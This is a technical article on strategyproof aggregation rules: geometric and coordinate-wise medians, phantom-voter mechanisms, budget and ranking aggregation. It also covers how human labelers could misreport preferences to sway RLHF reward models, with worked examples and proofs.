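The skewness depends on how uneven the resistance is. Let R be the resistance in the stiffest direction divided by the resistance in the softest, which is the ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In two dimensions, the skewness is

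$$\frac{1 + R}{2\sqrt{R}} - 1$$

The skewness is 0 when R is 1, 0.25 when R is 4, and 4.05 when R is 100. In the four-corner arrangement, R equals $X^2$, so when X is 10, the skewness is 4.05 and the maximum gain is 5.05.

For more than two dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove only that the skewness lies between this value and R − 1, which for R = 100 means between 4.05 and 99. The Kantorovich inequality, a classical result in matrix algebra, implies that the formula is exact in any number of dimensions, so the skewness for R = 100 is 4.05.

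### A guarantee for large groups

By the second theorem, the geometric median is asymptotically alpha-strategyproof, where alpha is the skewness of the Hessian. "Asymptotically" means that for any margin and any chance of failure, however small, the strategic gain in any large enough group is at most 1 + alpha plus that margin for all targets and false reports, except with that chance of failure.

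The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The other participants' reports are independent draws from a single probability distribution.
- The report vectors have at least five dimensions.
- All reports fall in a convex open region where the distribution has a smooth density, meaning that the density and its rate of change vary continuously.
- The average length of a report vector is finite.

The theorem does not require the other participants to be honest, because the distribution describes their reports rather than their targets. It does require independence, so it does not cover groups that coordinate their reports. It also does not cover rubrics with only four attributes, or ratings on a five-point scale, which take only a few exact values and so have no density.

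The condition on dimension comes from the proof method. The Hessian describes the others' resistance reliably only if no report lies very close to the result, because a nearby report's pull can change direction abruptly. In high dimensions, random reports are rarely that close. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not show that the conclusion fails in fewer than five dimensions. The theorem also doesn't specify how many participants are enough, so it is hard to apply to a panel of 20 or even a platform with 2,000 users.

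A designer with a large group can still use the theorem as a rough check. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the reports can serve as an estimate of the distribution, so the designer can add up each report's contribution to the Hessian, find R and calculate alpha. If the reports are already strategic, the result reflects the incentive to lie given what others have reported, which may differ from the incentive if everyone were honest.

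### Why a wide spread of opinion may not matter much

R can be far smaller than the ratio between the spreads of opinion in two directions. Suppose reports in two dimensions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation 10 times as large in the first dimension as in the second. The Hessian then gives an R of only 2.7 and an alpha of 0.13. If the standard deviation is 40 times as large, R is 4.1 and alpha is 0.26. An R of 100 would require a ratio of standard deviations above $10^{43}$.

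The four-corner arrangement reaches an R of 100 when the camps are only 10 times as far from the center in one direction as in the other, because nobody is in the middle. A normal distribution is densest at the center, so some reports are close to the result on every side. These few reports strongly limit how far the result can move sideways, which makes the reachable set much rounder. The geometric median therefore gives people the strongest incentive to misreport when they have split into distant camps, which is also when they may care most about the outcome.

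### An experiment with 5,000 allies

El-Mhamdi and colleagues used a simulation to test how the gain from misreporting changes when opinions vary more in one dimension than in another. They drew 500,000 report vectors from two-dimensional normal distributions and added 5,000 strategic voters who all had the same target. The variances in the two dimensions were c and 1/c, so the ratio of the standard deviations was c.

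To look for a target where lying would help, they found the furthest result the 5,000 voters could reach in each dimension and combined the two values. They then tried a grid of false reports around this target and recorded the best one. The gain increased with c, as the theory predicts. Their plot covers values of c up to about 40, and its alpha axis is labelled only up to 0.15.

This is consistent with the Hessian calculation. At c = 40, the formula gives an alpha of 0.26 for the worst possible target, but about 0.18 for a target chosen the way El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe. Finding the largest possible gain would have required a different target. A grid search can also miss the best lie, so the results are lower limits on what the voters could gain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that an effective attack may exist even when a search finds none.

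The simulation does not directly test their second theorem, which applies in at least five dimensions to one participant whose share of the votes approaches zero. The simulation has a coalition with about 1% of the votes, in two dimensions. The coalition is more relevant to organized manipulation, because a single participant's influence shrinks as the group grows, while a coalition with a fixed share of the votes can keep moving the result by about the same distance.

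### When some dimensions matter more

The limit on the gain changes for participants who care more about some dimensions than others. If the matrix S contains a participant's weights, they want $\|S(z - t)\|$ to be as small as possible, where z is the result and t the target. The third theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues says that, under the same assumptions, alpha for this participant is the skewness of

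$$S^{-1} H S^{-1}$$

They give only a sketch of the proof and say that a rigorous version would follow the steps of the second theorem's proof.

Suppose there are two dimensions, participants are more divided on the first, and R is 4. A participant who cares equally about both dimensions has an alpha of 0.25. If a participant gives the first dimension five times the weight of the second, the ratio in the formula becomes 4 × 25 = 100, and alpha rises to 4.05. If a participant gives the second dimension twice the weight of the first, the ratio becomes 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and they have no incentive to lie.

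The geometric median moves most easily along the dimension on which participants are most divided. Someone who cares mainly about that dimension therefore has a strong reason to give up some influence on the others and concentrate nearly all of it there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the ordinary geometric median is unsuitable when most voters consider the most polarized dimensions the most important, as seems to be true in many disputes over content moderation.

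### Rescaling the reports to remove the incentive

The proposed remedy is the skewed geometric median, for which the designer first rescales the reports with a matrix Σ. The rescaling changes how strongly the group resists movement of the median in each direction. The formula for alpha stays the same, except that H is replaced by $H_\Sigma$, the new Hessian measured in the original units.

The published theorem gives the wrong condition for the incentive to disappear, $H_\Sigma = S^{1/2}$. The formula gives zero only when $S^{-1} H_\Sigma S^{-1}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which requires $H_\Sigma$ to be proportional to $S^2$. The paper's worked example and a later proof in its appendix both use $S^2$. If a participant gives the first of two dimensions four times the weight of the second, a designer who aimed for $S^{1/2}$ would leave an alpha of 0.59 rather than zero.

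The remedy works in a small example. Suppose 40% of participants report (1, 0), 40% report (−1, 0), 10% report (0, 1) and 10% report (0, −1). R is 4, so a participant who cares equally about both dimensions has an alpha of 0.25. If the designer stretches the first dimension by a factor of 1.59, the cube root of 4, alpha falls to zero. A single participant can then move the result 37% less along the first dimension than before, and 59% more along the second. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want this effect, which gives each voter more say on matters that divide people less.

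Stretching the first dimension reduces the gain from misreporting because a given change in that dimension becomes a longer step, and the other participants resist it more. Shrinking it by half would instead raise alpha from 0.25 to 1.92 in this example. This mistake is easy to make because El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the remedy as giving voters less than a unit of force along polarized dimensions, which suggests shrinking those dimensions.

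The right matrix is hard to find because every rescaling changes the directions and distances of the reports, and can also change the median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable matrix always exists, whether it is unique apart from overall scale, and how to compute it. No later paper appears to have answered these questions.

Rescaling can fail completely, as it does in the paper's four-corner arrangement. If the designer stretches either axis by any amount, the ratio R stays at $X^2$, because the change in the reports' positions exactly offsets the change in units. Stretching along a tilted direction never lowers R. For a participant who cares equally about both dimensions, no skewed geometric median reduces alpha in this arrangement. This doesn't settle the open question, because four exact points in two dimensions don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

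The Hettmansperger–Randles estimator is a standard way to choose scales from the data, but statisticians designed it for a different purpose. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes how it finds a center and a set of scales together so that the answer does not depend on the original units. Computing it raises a similar difficulty, as *Robust signal dimension estimation via SURE* (2022) reports no known study of the conditions that would guarantee a unique solution.

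This estimator can greatly increase the incentive to lie when it is used as a voting rule. With normally distributed reports, it shrinks the dimensions where opinions are widely spread until the spread is equal in all directions. A participant who measured errors in these rescaled units would gain nothing by lying, but alpha goes up for one who cares equally about the original dimensions. If the standard deviation is 10 times as large in one of two dimensions as in the other, alpha rises from 0.13 to 4.05.

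El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that if two participants weight the dimensions in different proportions, no skewed geometric median, however its scales are chosen, is asymptotically strategyproof for both. The designer may still find a good compromise. Suppose, for example, that some participants care equally about two dimensions and the rest give the first twice the weight of the second. If a rescaling can make the group resist twice as strongly along the first dimension as along the second, both kinds of participant have an alpha of 0.06. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave the best compromise for larger sets of preferences as another open problem.

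Rescaling also cannot make the rule exactly strategyproof in a group of fixed size. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) cites a 1984 result by Kim and Roush that, in two dimensions, any strategyproof rule that treats all participants alike and never jumps in response to a tiny change in a report must be a generalized coordinate-wise median, which a skewed geometric median is not.

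### Whether lying feeds on itself

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that strategic voting could start a vicious cycle. They argue that the best false report is closer to the dimensions along which other reports are spread out. If everyone misreports this way, the reports line up even more along the most polarized dimension, which increases the incentive to misreport, until all other dimensions in effect stop counting. They infer this from the proof of their first theorem but neither prove nor simulate it.

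The first step of the argument holds for participants with distant targets in a large group. Suppose R is 4 and someone's target lies in the direction (1, 1) from the result. Their best pull is in the direction (4, 1), because each unit of force moves the result four times as far along the first, softer dimension as along the second. In general, participants gain most by multiplying their emphasis on the softer dimension by R.

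The next step depends on which false report the participant chooses. Every report along the same half-line from the result pulls it in the same direction with the same force, so the participant has no reason to prefer one. But the choice matters for everyone else, since a nearby report resists sideways movement of the result more strongly than a distant one. In the three-person example, the third participant can get their best result by reporting either (0.433, 0.75), which is closer to the line through the other two reports than their target is, or (0, 1.5), which is further away.

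A simple model shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose people's true targets follow a two-dimensional normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice as large in the first dimension as in the second. In each round, everyone chooses the best direction to pull, given the others' previous reports.

If all reports must lie at the same distance from the center, R starts at 2 and doubles in every round without end. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this vicious cycle. A rule that forces every report vector to the same length could produce a similar cycle.

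If people report their true position in the first dimension and understate their position in the second, each of them still pulls in the best direction. But R starts at 1.4 and settles at about 1.9, where alpha is only 0.05. The cycle stops because many reports remain near the center and resist movement of the median in every direction.

Both versions also assume that people bother to lie. In a large group, someone with a distant target can multiply their influence by lying and still barely change the result, so lying may not be worth the effort. The cycle is more plausible when organized groups vote together, because each group can move the result noticeably.

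## Medians taken one coordinate at a time

Under the geometric median, a participant can gain by misreporting because they can give up influence on one coordinate for more influence on another. The coordinate-wise median prevents this by taking the ordinary median of each coordinate separately, so a report on one coordinate doesn't affect the others. No single participant can then gain by lying, as long as what they want on one coordinate doesn't depend on the rest. But the combined result can be one that everybody dislikes or that makes no sense as a decision.

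### Why a median leaves nothing to gain

Suppose four people report 2, 4, 7 and 9 on a single scale, and a fifth has yet to report. If the fifth report is between 4 and 7, it becomes the median. A lower report makes the median 4, and a higher one makes it 7. The fifth person can therefore only get a result from 4 to 7, and reporting honestly always gives them the one closest to what they want. If they want 10, for example, they get 7 whether they report 10 or 1,000.

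The argument works for all single-peaked preferences, meaning that a person has one ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it on either side. The person may mind a result that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount.

When the number of reports is even, returning the midpoint of the two middle reports can give people an incentive to misreport. If two people want 0 and 1, honest reports give 0.5, but the first person can get exactly 0 by reporting −1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that adding one fictitious participant with a fixed report solves this problem, because the number of reports is then odd.

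### Moulin's fixed votes

Fixed votes turn out to generate all the reasonable strategyproof rules on a line. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask each of $n$ participants only for their ideal point. He proved that every such rule that is strategyproof, treats participants alike and is efficient has the form

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \text{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

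where the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}$ do not depend on the reports. "Efficient" means that no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Later writers call the fixed numbers phantoms. Without the demand for efficiency, a rule can have $n+1$ phantoms, enough to outvote the participants.

A designer can choose how the rule behaves by placing the phantoms. With five participants and four phantoms, putting two phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, and putting all four at the bottom gives the lowest report. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, two reports of 1 and three of 0 give 0.4, the same as the mean. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) shows that for a budget with two items, only this even spacing always divides the money in proportion to support when each participant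 wants to spend everything on one item.

From 1954, the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies, used a related rule to set its total annual output (Border and Jordan, 1981, *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*). Each company voted for a level, and the consortium adopted the highest level that companies holding at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes. A company that wanted a higher total could not raise it by exaggerating.

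### From a line to several coordinates

Under a coordinate-wise median, a participant who reports honestly makes the error on every coordinate as small as they can. Straight-line distance grows with each of these errors, so honesty minimizes it too. The same is true if the participant cares more about some coordinates than others.

Despite this protection, an honest participant can get a worse result than under the geometric median. In the earlier example, one participant reports (0, 0), another reports a point far to the right, and a third wants (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), and the third participant can't bring it closer to (0, 1) by changing their report. The result is a distance of 1 from their target, whereas the geometric median would have been 0.577 away if they had reported honestly.

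It also does not limit how much influence one report has. Suppose again that 100,000 people are split equally among (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and one more person reports (6, 0.5). The coordinate-wise median is then (6, 0.5), because on each coordinate this report falls between two groups of 50,000. The same person could move the geometric median by only about 0.01. The newcomer has no reason to misreport under the coordinate-wise median, but if their report were a random error, the error would decide the result. However, a corrupted minority can never push a coordinate outside the range of the honest reports on it, so the breakdown point is one half, as for the geometric median.

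Three characterizations show how little choice a designer has beyond medians of this kind. They differ in the preferences they assume:

- **Straight-line distance in the plane.** Kim and Roush (1984), in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, proved that any continuous, strategyproof rule that treats participants alike takes a median with phantoms on each coordinate, for some choice of axes. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, add from later work that, with an odd number of participants, an efficient rule in the plane can have no phantoms at all. In three or more dimensions, Kim and Roush found, efficiency is impossible.
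- **Separable preferences in any number of dimensions.** Under these, a participant's ranking of the possible values of one coordinate never depends on the other coordinates. Border and Jordan proved that a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must decide each coordinate by its own one-dimensional strategyproof rule. They do not require it to treat participants alike, so each coordinate could have a different dictator.
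- **Single-peaked preferences on a grid.** Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, recount a 1993 theorem by Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti. It assumes that moving any coordinate toward a participant's ideal value is always an improvement, whatever the other coordinates are. How a participant compares values on opposite sides of the ideal may depend on the other coordinates. The strategyproof rules that ask only for ideal points are again generalized medians, one for each coordinate.

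The theorem of Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti describes a rule by specifying, for each value of a coordinate, which groups of participants can hold the coordinate at or below that value. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description to the one that uses phantoms.

### When one setting makes up for another

Many real preferences link the coordinates. Take the content-moderation system with a review deadline and a number of complaints that triggers a review. A participant may think that a shorter deadline makes up for a higher number of complaints. Let $x$ be the change in the deadline in hours and $y$ the change in the number of complaints, and suppose this participant wants no change in either but measures their dissatisfaction by

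$$x^2 + xy + y^2$$

Two other participants report (−3, 2) and (3, 2). If the participant honestly reports (0, 0), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 2) and their dissatisfaction is 4. The other two reports fix the number of complaints at 2, but the participant can set the deadline anywhere from −3 to 3. By reporting (−1, 0), they move the median to (−1, 2) and reduce their dissatisfaction to 3.

Border and Jordan prove that asking participants how they link the settings, and adjusting their votes accordingly, cannot fix this in general. If participants may have preferences with even slight links of this kind, the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship. To see why, suppose one person decides the deadline and another decides the number of complaints. If the rule adjusts the deadline for the number of complaints to suit the first person, the second can move the deadline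 by changing their report on complaints, which gives them a reason to misreport.

The problem disappears if everyone links the settings in the same known way. In this example, the designer can hold the vote on $x+y$, the overall leniency, and $x-y$, the balance between the two settings, because $x^2+xy+y^2$ equals $\tfrac{3}{4}(x+y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$. The three reports then have a median of 0 on both, so nothing changes. Border and Jordan leave open whether a rule other than dictatorship could work if people linked the coordinates differently but the designer knew each person's links in advance.

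### The choice of axes and the loss in total distance

If participants care only about straight-line distance, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof on any set of perpendicular axes, but different axes can give different results. Suppose three people report (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). On the original axes, the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes it to (0, 1). The geometric median is (0, 1) whichever way the axes point.

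Changing the units of one coordinate can change the decision under the geometric median but not under the coordinate-wise median. The coordinate-wise median does, however, require a choice of axes. For reward parameters, the axes are the features the developer chose to measure. Turning the axes also brings back the incentive to lie for anyone who gives the original coordinates unequal weight, because the value they prefer on one new axis then depends on the outcome on the others.

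The same three reports show what strategyproofness can cost. The total distance from the participants is 5 at (0, 0) and 4.47 at (0, 1), so the coordinate-wise median is about 12% worse than the best possible point. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that this is the worst case for three people. For any odd number $n$ in the plane, the total distance under the coordinate-wise median is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1}$$

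times the minimum, and some set of reports reaches this ratio. It is 1.118 for three people and 1.202 for five, and approaches 1.414 as the group grows. No other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats participants alike has a lower worst-case ratio. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{d}$, according to an earlier result that they cite, which would allow a loss of up to 124% with five attributes.

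### A budget that spends nothing

In three dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can also fall outside the convex hull of the reports, as in the earlier example of three people who each want the whole budget for a different item. They report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the rule returns (0, 0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from each target. The geometric median, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is 0.816 from each, so everyone would prefer it.

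No one can fix this alone. The first person cannot raise spending on their own item, because the other two both report 0 for it, and can only add money to the items they don't want. But if all three report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the coordinate-wise median is the same and all of them gain, so the rule is strategyproof against individuals but not against groups.

Such a pact is fragile, however. Any two of the three could leave it and both report (1/2, 1/2, 0), or the equivalent for their own items, which would divide the money between them and bring each within 0.707 of their target. The pair's deal is fragile too, because if the first person goes back to reporting (1, 0, 0), the result becomes (1/2, 1/3, 0), which is 0.601 from that person's target. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that, on a grid with single-peaked preferences, a joint lie that benefits all its members is never self-enforcing, because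 some smaller group can always gain by leaving it in a way that its own members have no reason to abandon. This instability gives little protection against joint lies if the members can bind one another, for example by contract.

Under a coordinate-wise median, a group whose members all share one target cannot gain by lying, even if it can force its members to stick to an agreed lie. On each coordinate, a false report can only leave the result where it was or push it away from the shared target. Members can gain by lying together only if they have different targets and make concessions to one another across coordinates. Under the geometric median, by contrast, the 5,000 allies in the experiment by El-Mhamdi and colleagues gained by lying even though they shared a single target.

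### Phantoms that move until the budget balances

Freeman and colleagues fix the budget rule by moving the phantoms. Each item gets the same $n+1$ phantoms, which all start at 0 and rise toward 1. The medians rise with them, and the rule stops when the medians add up to one. Dividing every coordinate of the original result by their sum would not work, since (0, 0, 0) has a sum of zero.

In their main example, the independent markets rule, the phantoms are evenly spaced at $0, t, 2t, \dots, nt$. For the three people above, each item has reports of 0, 0 and 1 and phantoms at 0, $t$, $2t$ and $3t$, so its median is $t$. The three medians add up to one when $t$ is 1/3, so the rule returns an even split. If the reports are instead (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), the phantoms stop at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

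Because the reports affect where the phantoms stop, someone might hope to gain by moving them. Freeman and colleagues prove that this never works if participants measure distance by adding up the absolute differences on all items. They consider a lie in two stages:

1. With the phantoms held still, the lie can only push medians away from the liar's own proposal. Call the total damage $D$.
2. The phantoms then move to restore the sum to one. The medians have to move by at most $D$ in total to do this, so even if every movement helps the liar, it only makes up for the damage.

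The guarantee depends on measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences. It fails for straight-line distance, even with two participants. Suppose one participant wants (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the other reports (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the first reports honestly, the independent markets rule returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the first reports (0, 0.7, 0.3), the rule returns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The sum of absolute differences from the first participant's target is 0.6 in both cases, but the straight-line distance falls from 0.424 to 0.374. The lie spreads the error more evenly across the items, which lowers the straight-line distance because squaring gives large errors more weight.

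Designers of these rules also have to choose between proportionality and efficiency. Freeman and colleagues show that only one moving-phantom rule is efficient, and it strongly favors majorities. If 100 people want to spend the whole budget on one item and 99 want to spend it all on another, this rule gives everything to the first item. The independent markets rule would divide the money 100 to 99, but it sometimes produces a budget when another would be better for everyone.

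de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found further rules that are strategyproof in the same sense. Most of them start from the result of a moving-phantom rule, cap the largest share and spread the excess evenly over the other items. But the known limits on how close moving-phantom rules can come to the mean in the worst case also apply to every other continuous strategyproof rule that treats people and items alike. With three items, any such rule sometimes assigns at least a third of the budget differently from the mean.

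### Rankings have no such escape

Reports can also be rankings, such as a labeler's ordering of several answers. A ranking of four answers amounts to six yes-or-no entries, one for each pair, and the median of each entry is the majority's choice on that pair. But as with the budget, medians that are each sensible may not combine into a valid result. If three people rank three answers abc, bca and cab, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is not a ranking.

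The natural measure of distance between two rankings is the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of alternatives they order differently. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the reports. With suitable tie-breaking, it is strategyproof for up to three alternatives, but not for four. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives an example in which a participant's true ranking is bcda. If the participant reports it, the result is dabc, which disagrees with the true ranking on four pairs. Reporting cbda instead changes the result to cdab, which disagrees with the true ranking on only three.

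No other reasonable rule avoids the problem in general. In the conference version of the same paper, Eberl and Lederer (2026) announced that with at least four alternatives, no strategyproof rule both treats participants alike and ranks x above y whenever everyone does. The detailed theorem is slightly narrower, covering every even number of participants when there are five or more alternatives, and multiples of four when there are exactly four. Lederer reports that rules meeting all the conditions exist for four alternatives and three or five participants.

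A computer found the core of the proof. The researchers wrote the conditions for two participants and five alternatives as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula, showed in less than a minute that this formula cannot be satisfied. The readable version of this proof is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so the researchers also verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step.

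Participants can gain more by lying under some rules than under others. Lederer counts the pairs of alternatives that the result orders as a participant does, and divides the count after the participant's best lie by the count after an honest report. This ratio has no upper limit for the Borda count and similar scoring rules, because a participant whose honest report produces the exact reverse of their ranking, with no pairs in agreement, can sometimes gain by lying. With ten alternatives, the worst-case ratio is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule and 8 for a rule that orders alternatives by the worst position any participant gives them.

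### The three vector rules compared

This table assumes that an odd number of participants want the result to be as close as possible to their targets in straight-line distance.

| | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie by one participant | Can bring the result exactly to the liar's target | Never pays | Can pay, though large groups limit the gain |
| Joint lie | Can pay | Can pay, but only if members have different targets | Can pay, even if members share a target |
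| Outliers | One can move the result any distance | A minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far | A minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far |
| Convex hull of the reports | Always inside | Can fall outside in three or more dimensions | Always inside |
| New units for one coordinate | Same decision | Same decision | Decision can change |
| Rotated axes | Same decision | Decision can change | Same decision |

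## Strategic labelers when the combined reward trains a policy

Labelers in RLHF care about the answers that the trained system gives, not about how close the combined weights are to their own. This affects which misreports benefit them, because a large change in the combined weights may leave every answer the same, while a tiny one may change an answer.

### From weights to a policy

In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the developer gives each of $k$ labelers $n$ comparisons chosen in advance and keeps each labeler's answers in a separate dataset. Labeler $i$ either answers according to their true weights $\theta_i$ or lies by picking other weights and answering every comparison according to those.

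The value of a policy $\pi$ to labeler $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \cdot z_\pi$$

where $z_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs. Social welfare is the average of these values over all labelers, and the suboptimality of a policy is the difference between its social welfare and that of the best policy.

In this model, the length of the combined weight vector doesn't matter, because doubling every weight doubles every output's reward and leaves the best output unchanged. A false report can therefore bring the combined vector closer to the labeler's own without benefiting the labeler. In the earlier three-person example, a false report moved the geometric median from (0.289, 0.5) to (0.433, 0.75), a strategic gain of 1.155. Both points lie on the same line from (0, 0), so they lead to the same best outputs when used as reward weights.

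### One false set of weights

Suppose two labelers have true weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The system can give answer a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer b, with features (3/4, 0). The developer wants the answer with the highest total value. Labeler 1 can change the chosen answer from a to b by answering as if their weights were (1, −1).

| | Value to labeler 1 | Value to labeler 2 | True total | Total after the lie |
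|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Answer b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both labelers report honestly, the policy chooses a. If labeler 1 falsely claims to dislike a feature they don't care about, the policy chooses b, which raises labeler 1's value from 1/2 to 3/4, cuts labeler 2's to zero and reduces the true total from 1 to 3/4. The lie is hard to spot in the data because labeler 1 picks b over a about 68% of the time instead of 56%.

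Labeler 2 can restore answer a by reporting (0, 2), and labeler 1 can then restore b by reporting (1, −2). As with the mean, the two can keep exaggerating without limit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method that fits weights to each labeler and then maximizes average value, with an allowance for estimation error. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, another 2024 method, which maximizes the value to the worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Answer a is then worth 1/2 to both labelers, while b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), a seems worthless to them, and the method switches to b. If the policy can mix the two answers, it gives b about 57% of the time, and labeler 1 still gains. The lie raises the true total but lowers the value to the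 worst-off labeler, which the method is supposed to maximize.

### How one labeler can ruin the result

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single labeler can eliminate almost all of the group's welfare for a tiny personal gain. Suppose ten labelers care only about the first of three features, with weights (1, 0, 0), and an eleventh cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1, 0). Answer a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and answer b has features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). The total value across all eleven labelers is 9.999 for a and 0.01 for b.

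The eleventh labeler reports (0, 0, 10), although nobody cares about the third feature. This makes b appear to be worth 9.9995 in total, slightly more than a. The method therefore picks b, the true total falls from 9.999 to 0.01, and the liar gains 0.01. With other numbers, Kleine Buening and colleagues make the remaining welfare as small as they like.

The Bradley–Terry model makes this possible because it treats a more consistent choice as a stronger preference. Each of the ten honest labelers picks a over b about 73% of the time, while the liar picks b practically every time. The method therefore estimates the liar's preference as ten times as strong as each honest labeler's, which lets the liar outweigh all ten.

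The lie would fail if the developer rescaled all weight vectors to the same length, because the liar could then no longer match the other ten labelers. It would also fail under a coordinate-wise median. Ten of the eleven labelers report zero on the third feature, so the median there is zero whatever the liar reports.

### Lies in pooled comparisons

Ordinary RLHF pools all comparisons, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled reward then follows the Borda count. Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of labelers who prefer output $a$ to output $c$, and $\hat u$ for the fitted reward. With unlimited comparisons and every pair equally likely to come up, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward satisfies, for every output $a$,

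$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of pairwise wins the fitted reward predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. The predicted number rises with the output's reward, so an output with more actual wins must have a higher reward. The proof also covers the common practice of penalizing large rewards.

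Siththaranjan and colleagues don't work out how a labeler could gain by lying, but the numbers in one of their examples can be used to construct such a lie. In the example, 60% of labelers rank three outputs a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 10% rank them c, b, a. Output a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and these win rates add up to a score of 1.2. Output b beats a 40% of the time and c 90% of the time, for a score of 1.3. The trained system therefore prefers b, although most labelers prefer a.

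Supporters of a can change this by choosing c whenever they see b and c together. Each supporter who does so takes a win away from b without affecting a's score. If they make up more than a tenth of all labelers, b's score falls below 1.2 and a wins. They don't need to understand reward models or estimate anyone's weights.

In this example, the lie helps the group because a is worth 10 to its supporters and nothing to everyone else, an average of 6, while b averages 2.8. The Borda count ignores how strong preferences are, and the lie happens to correct for that. But in the earlier example with answers a and b, lying reduced total value.

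The Borda result depends on which pairs labelers see. If the developer showed them only a and b, a would win 60 to 40 and no supporter would have a reason to lie. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, extends the Borda interpretation to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. In that setting, an answer's score is its win rate against answers drawn from the starting model. The chapter warns that real labeling projects may show some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, more often than others, which changes the implicit voting rule.

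### What full strategyproofness costs

A developer could insist on a rule that no labeler can ever manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such rule must sometimes perform very badly. When the best policy has an average value close to 1, the loss can be at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

and the rule achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. With ten labelers, the worst case is a system that delivers a tenth of what it could. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the result holds even if the developer knows every reported weight exactly.

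The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem:

1. Take one prompt and a separate answer for each candidate. Give every answer its own feature, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking.
2. Set each labeler's weights to 1 for their favorite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and close to zero for the rest, in the right order.
3. Train a policy on these labelers and declare the answer it gives the winner. If no labeler can gain by lying in the RLHF problem, no voter can gain by lying in the election.
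4. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The rule must always follow one fixed labeler or only ever choose between two fixed answers.

Both kinds of rule can lose nearly all the value available to the labelers. Suppose one of ten labelers is a dictator whose favorite answer is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine. Another answer is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks the dictator's favorite, which has a total value of 1, over the other answer, which has a total value of 9.99. If the rule can only choose between two fixed answers, both may be worth almost nothing to every labeler.

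Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to randomized rules. In their example, each labeler has a private favorite that is nearly worthless to the others, and all of them share the same second choice. If ten labelers each value the shared choice at 0.99, its total value is 9.9, while each private favorite has a total value of about 1. They argue that a strategyproof randomized rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two answers, so it will rarely pick the shared choice.

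This part of the proof has a gap, because other strategyproof lotteries exist. A rule could draw one labeler at random, strike out each answer with probability one half, and let that labeler choose from what is left. Nobody gains by lying, yet the rule picks the shared choice a quarter of the time and achieves about 30% of the best welfare in this example, not 10%. That figure falls back to about 10% if every labeler has many private favorites, because at least one of a labeler's favorites almost always remains. The limit of $1/k$ may well hold for lotteries too, but the example in the paper doesn't prove it.

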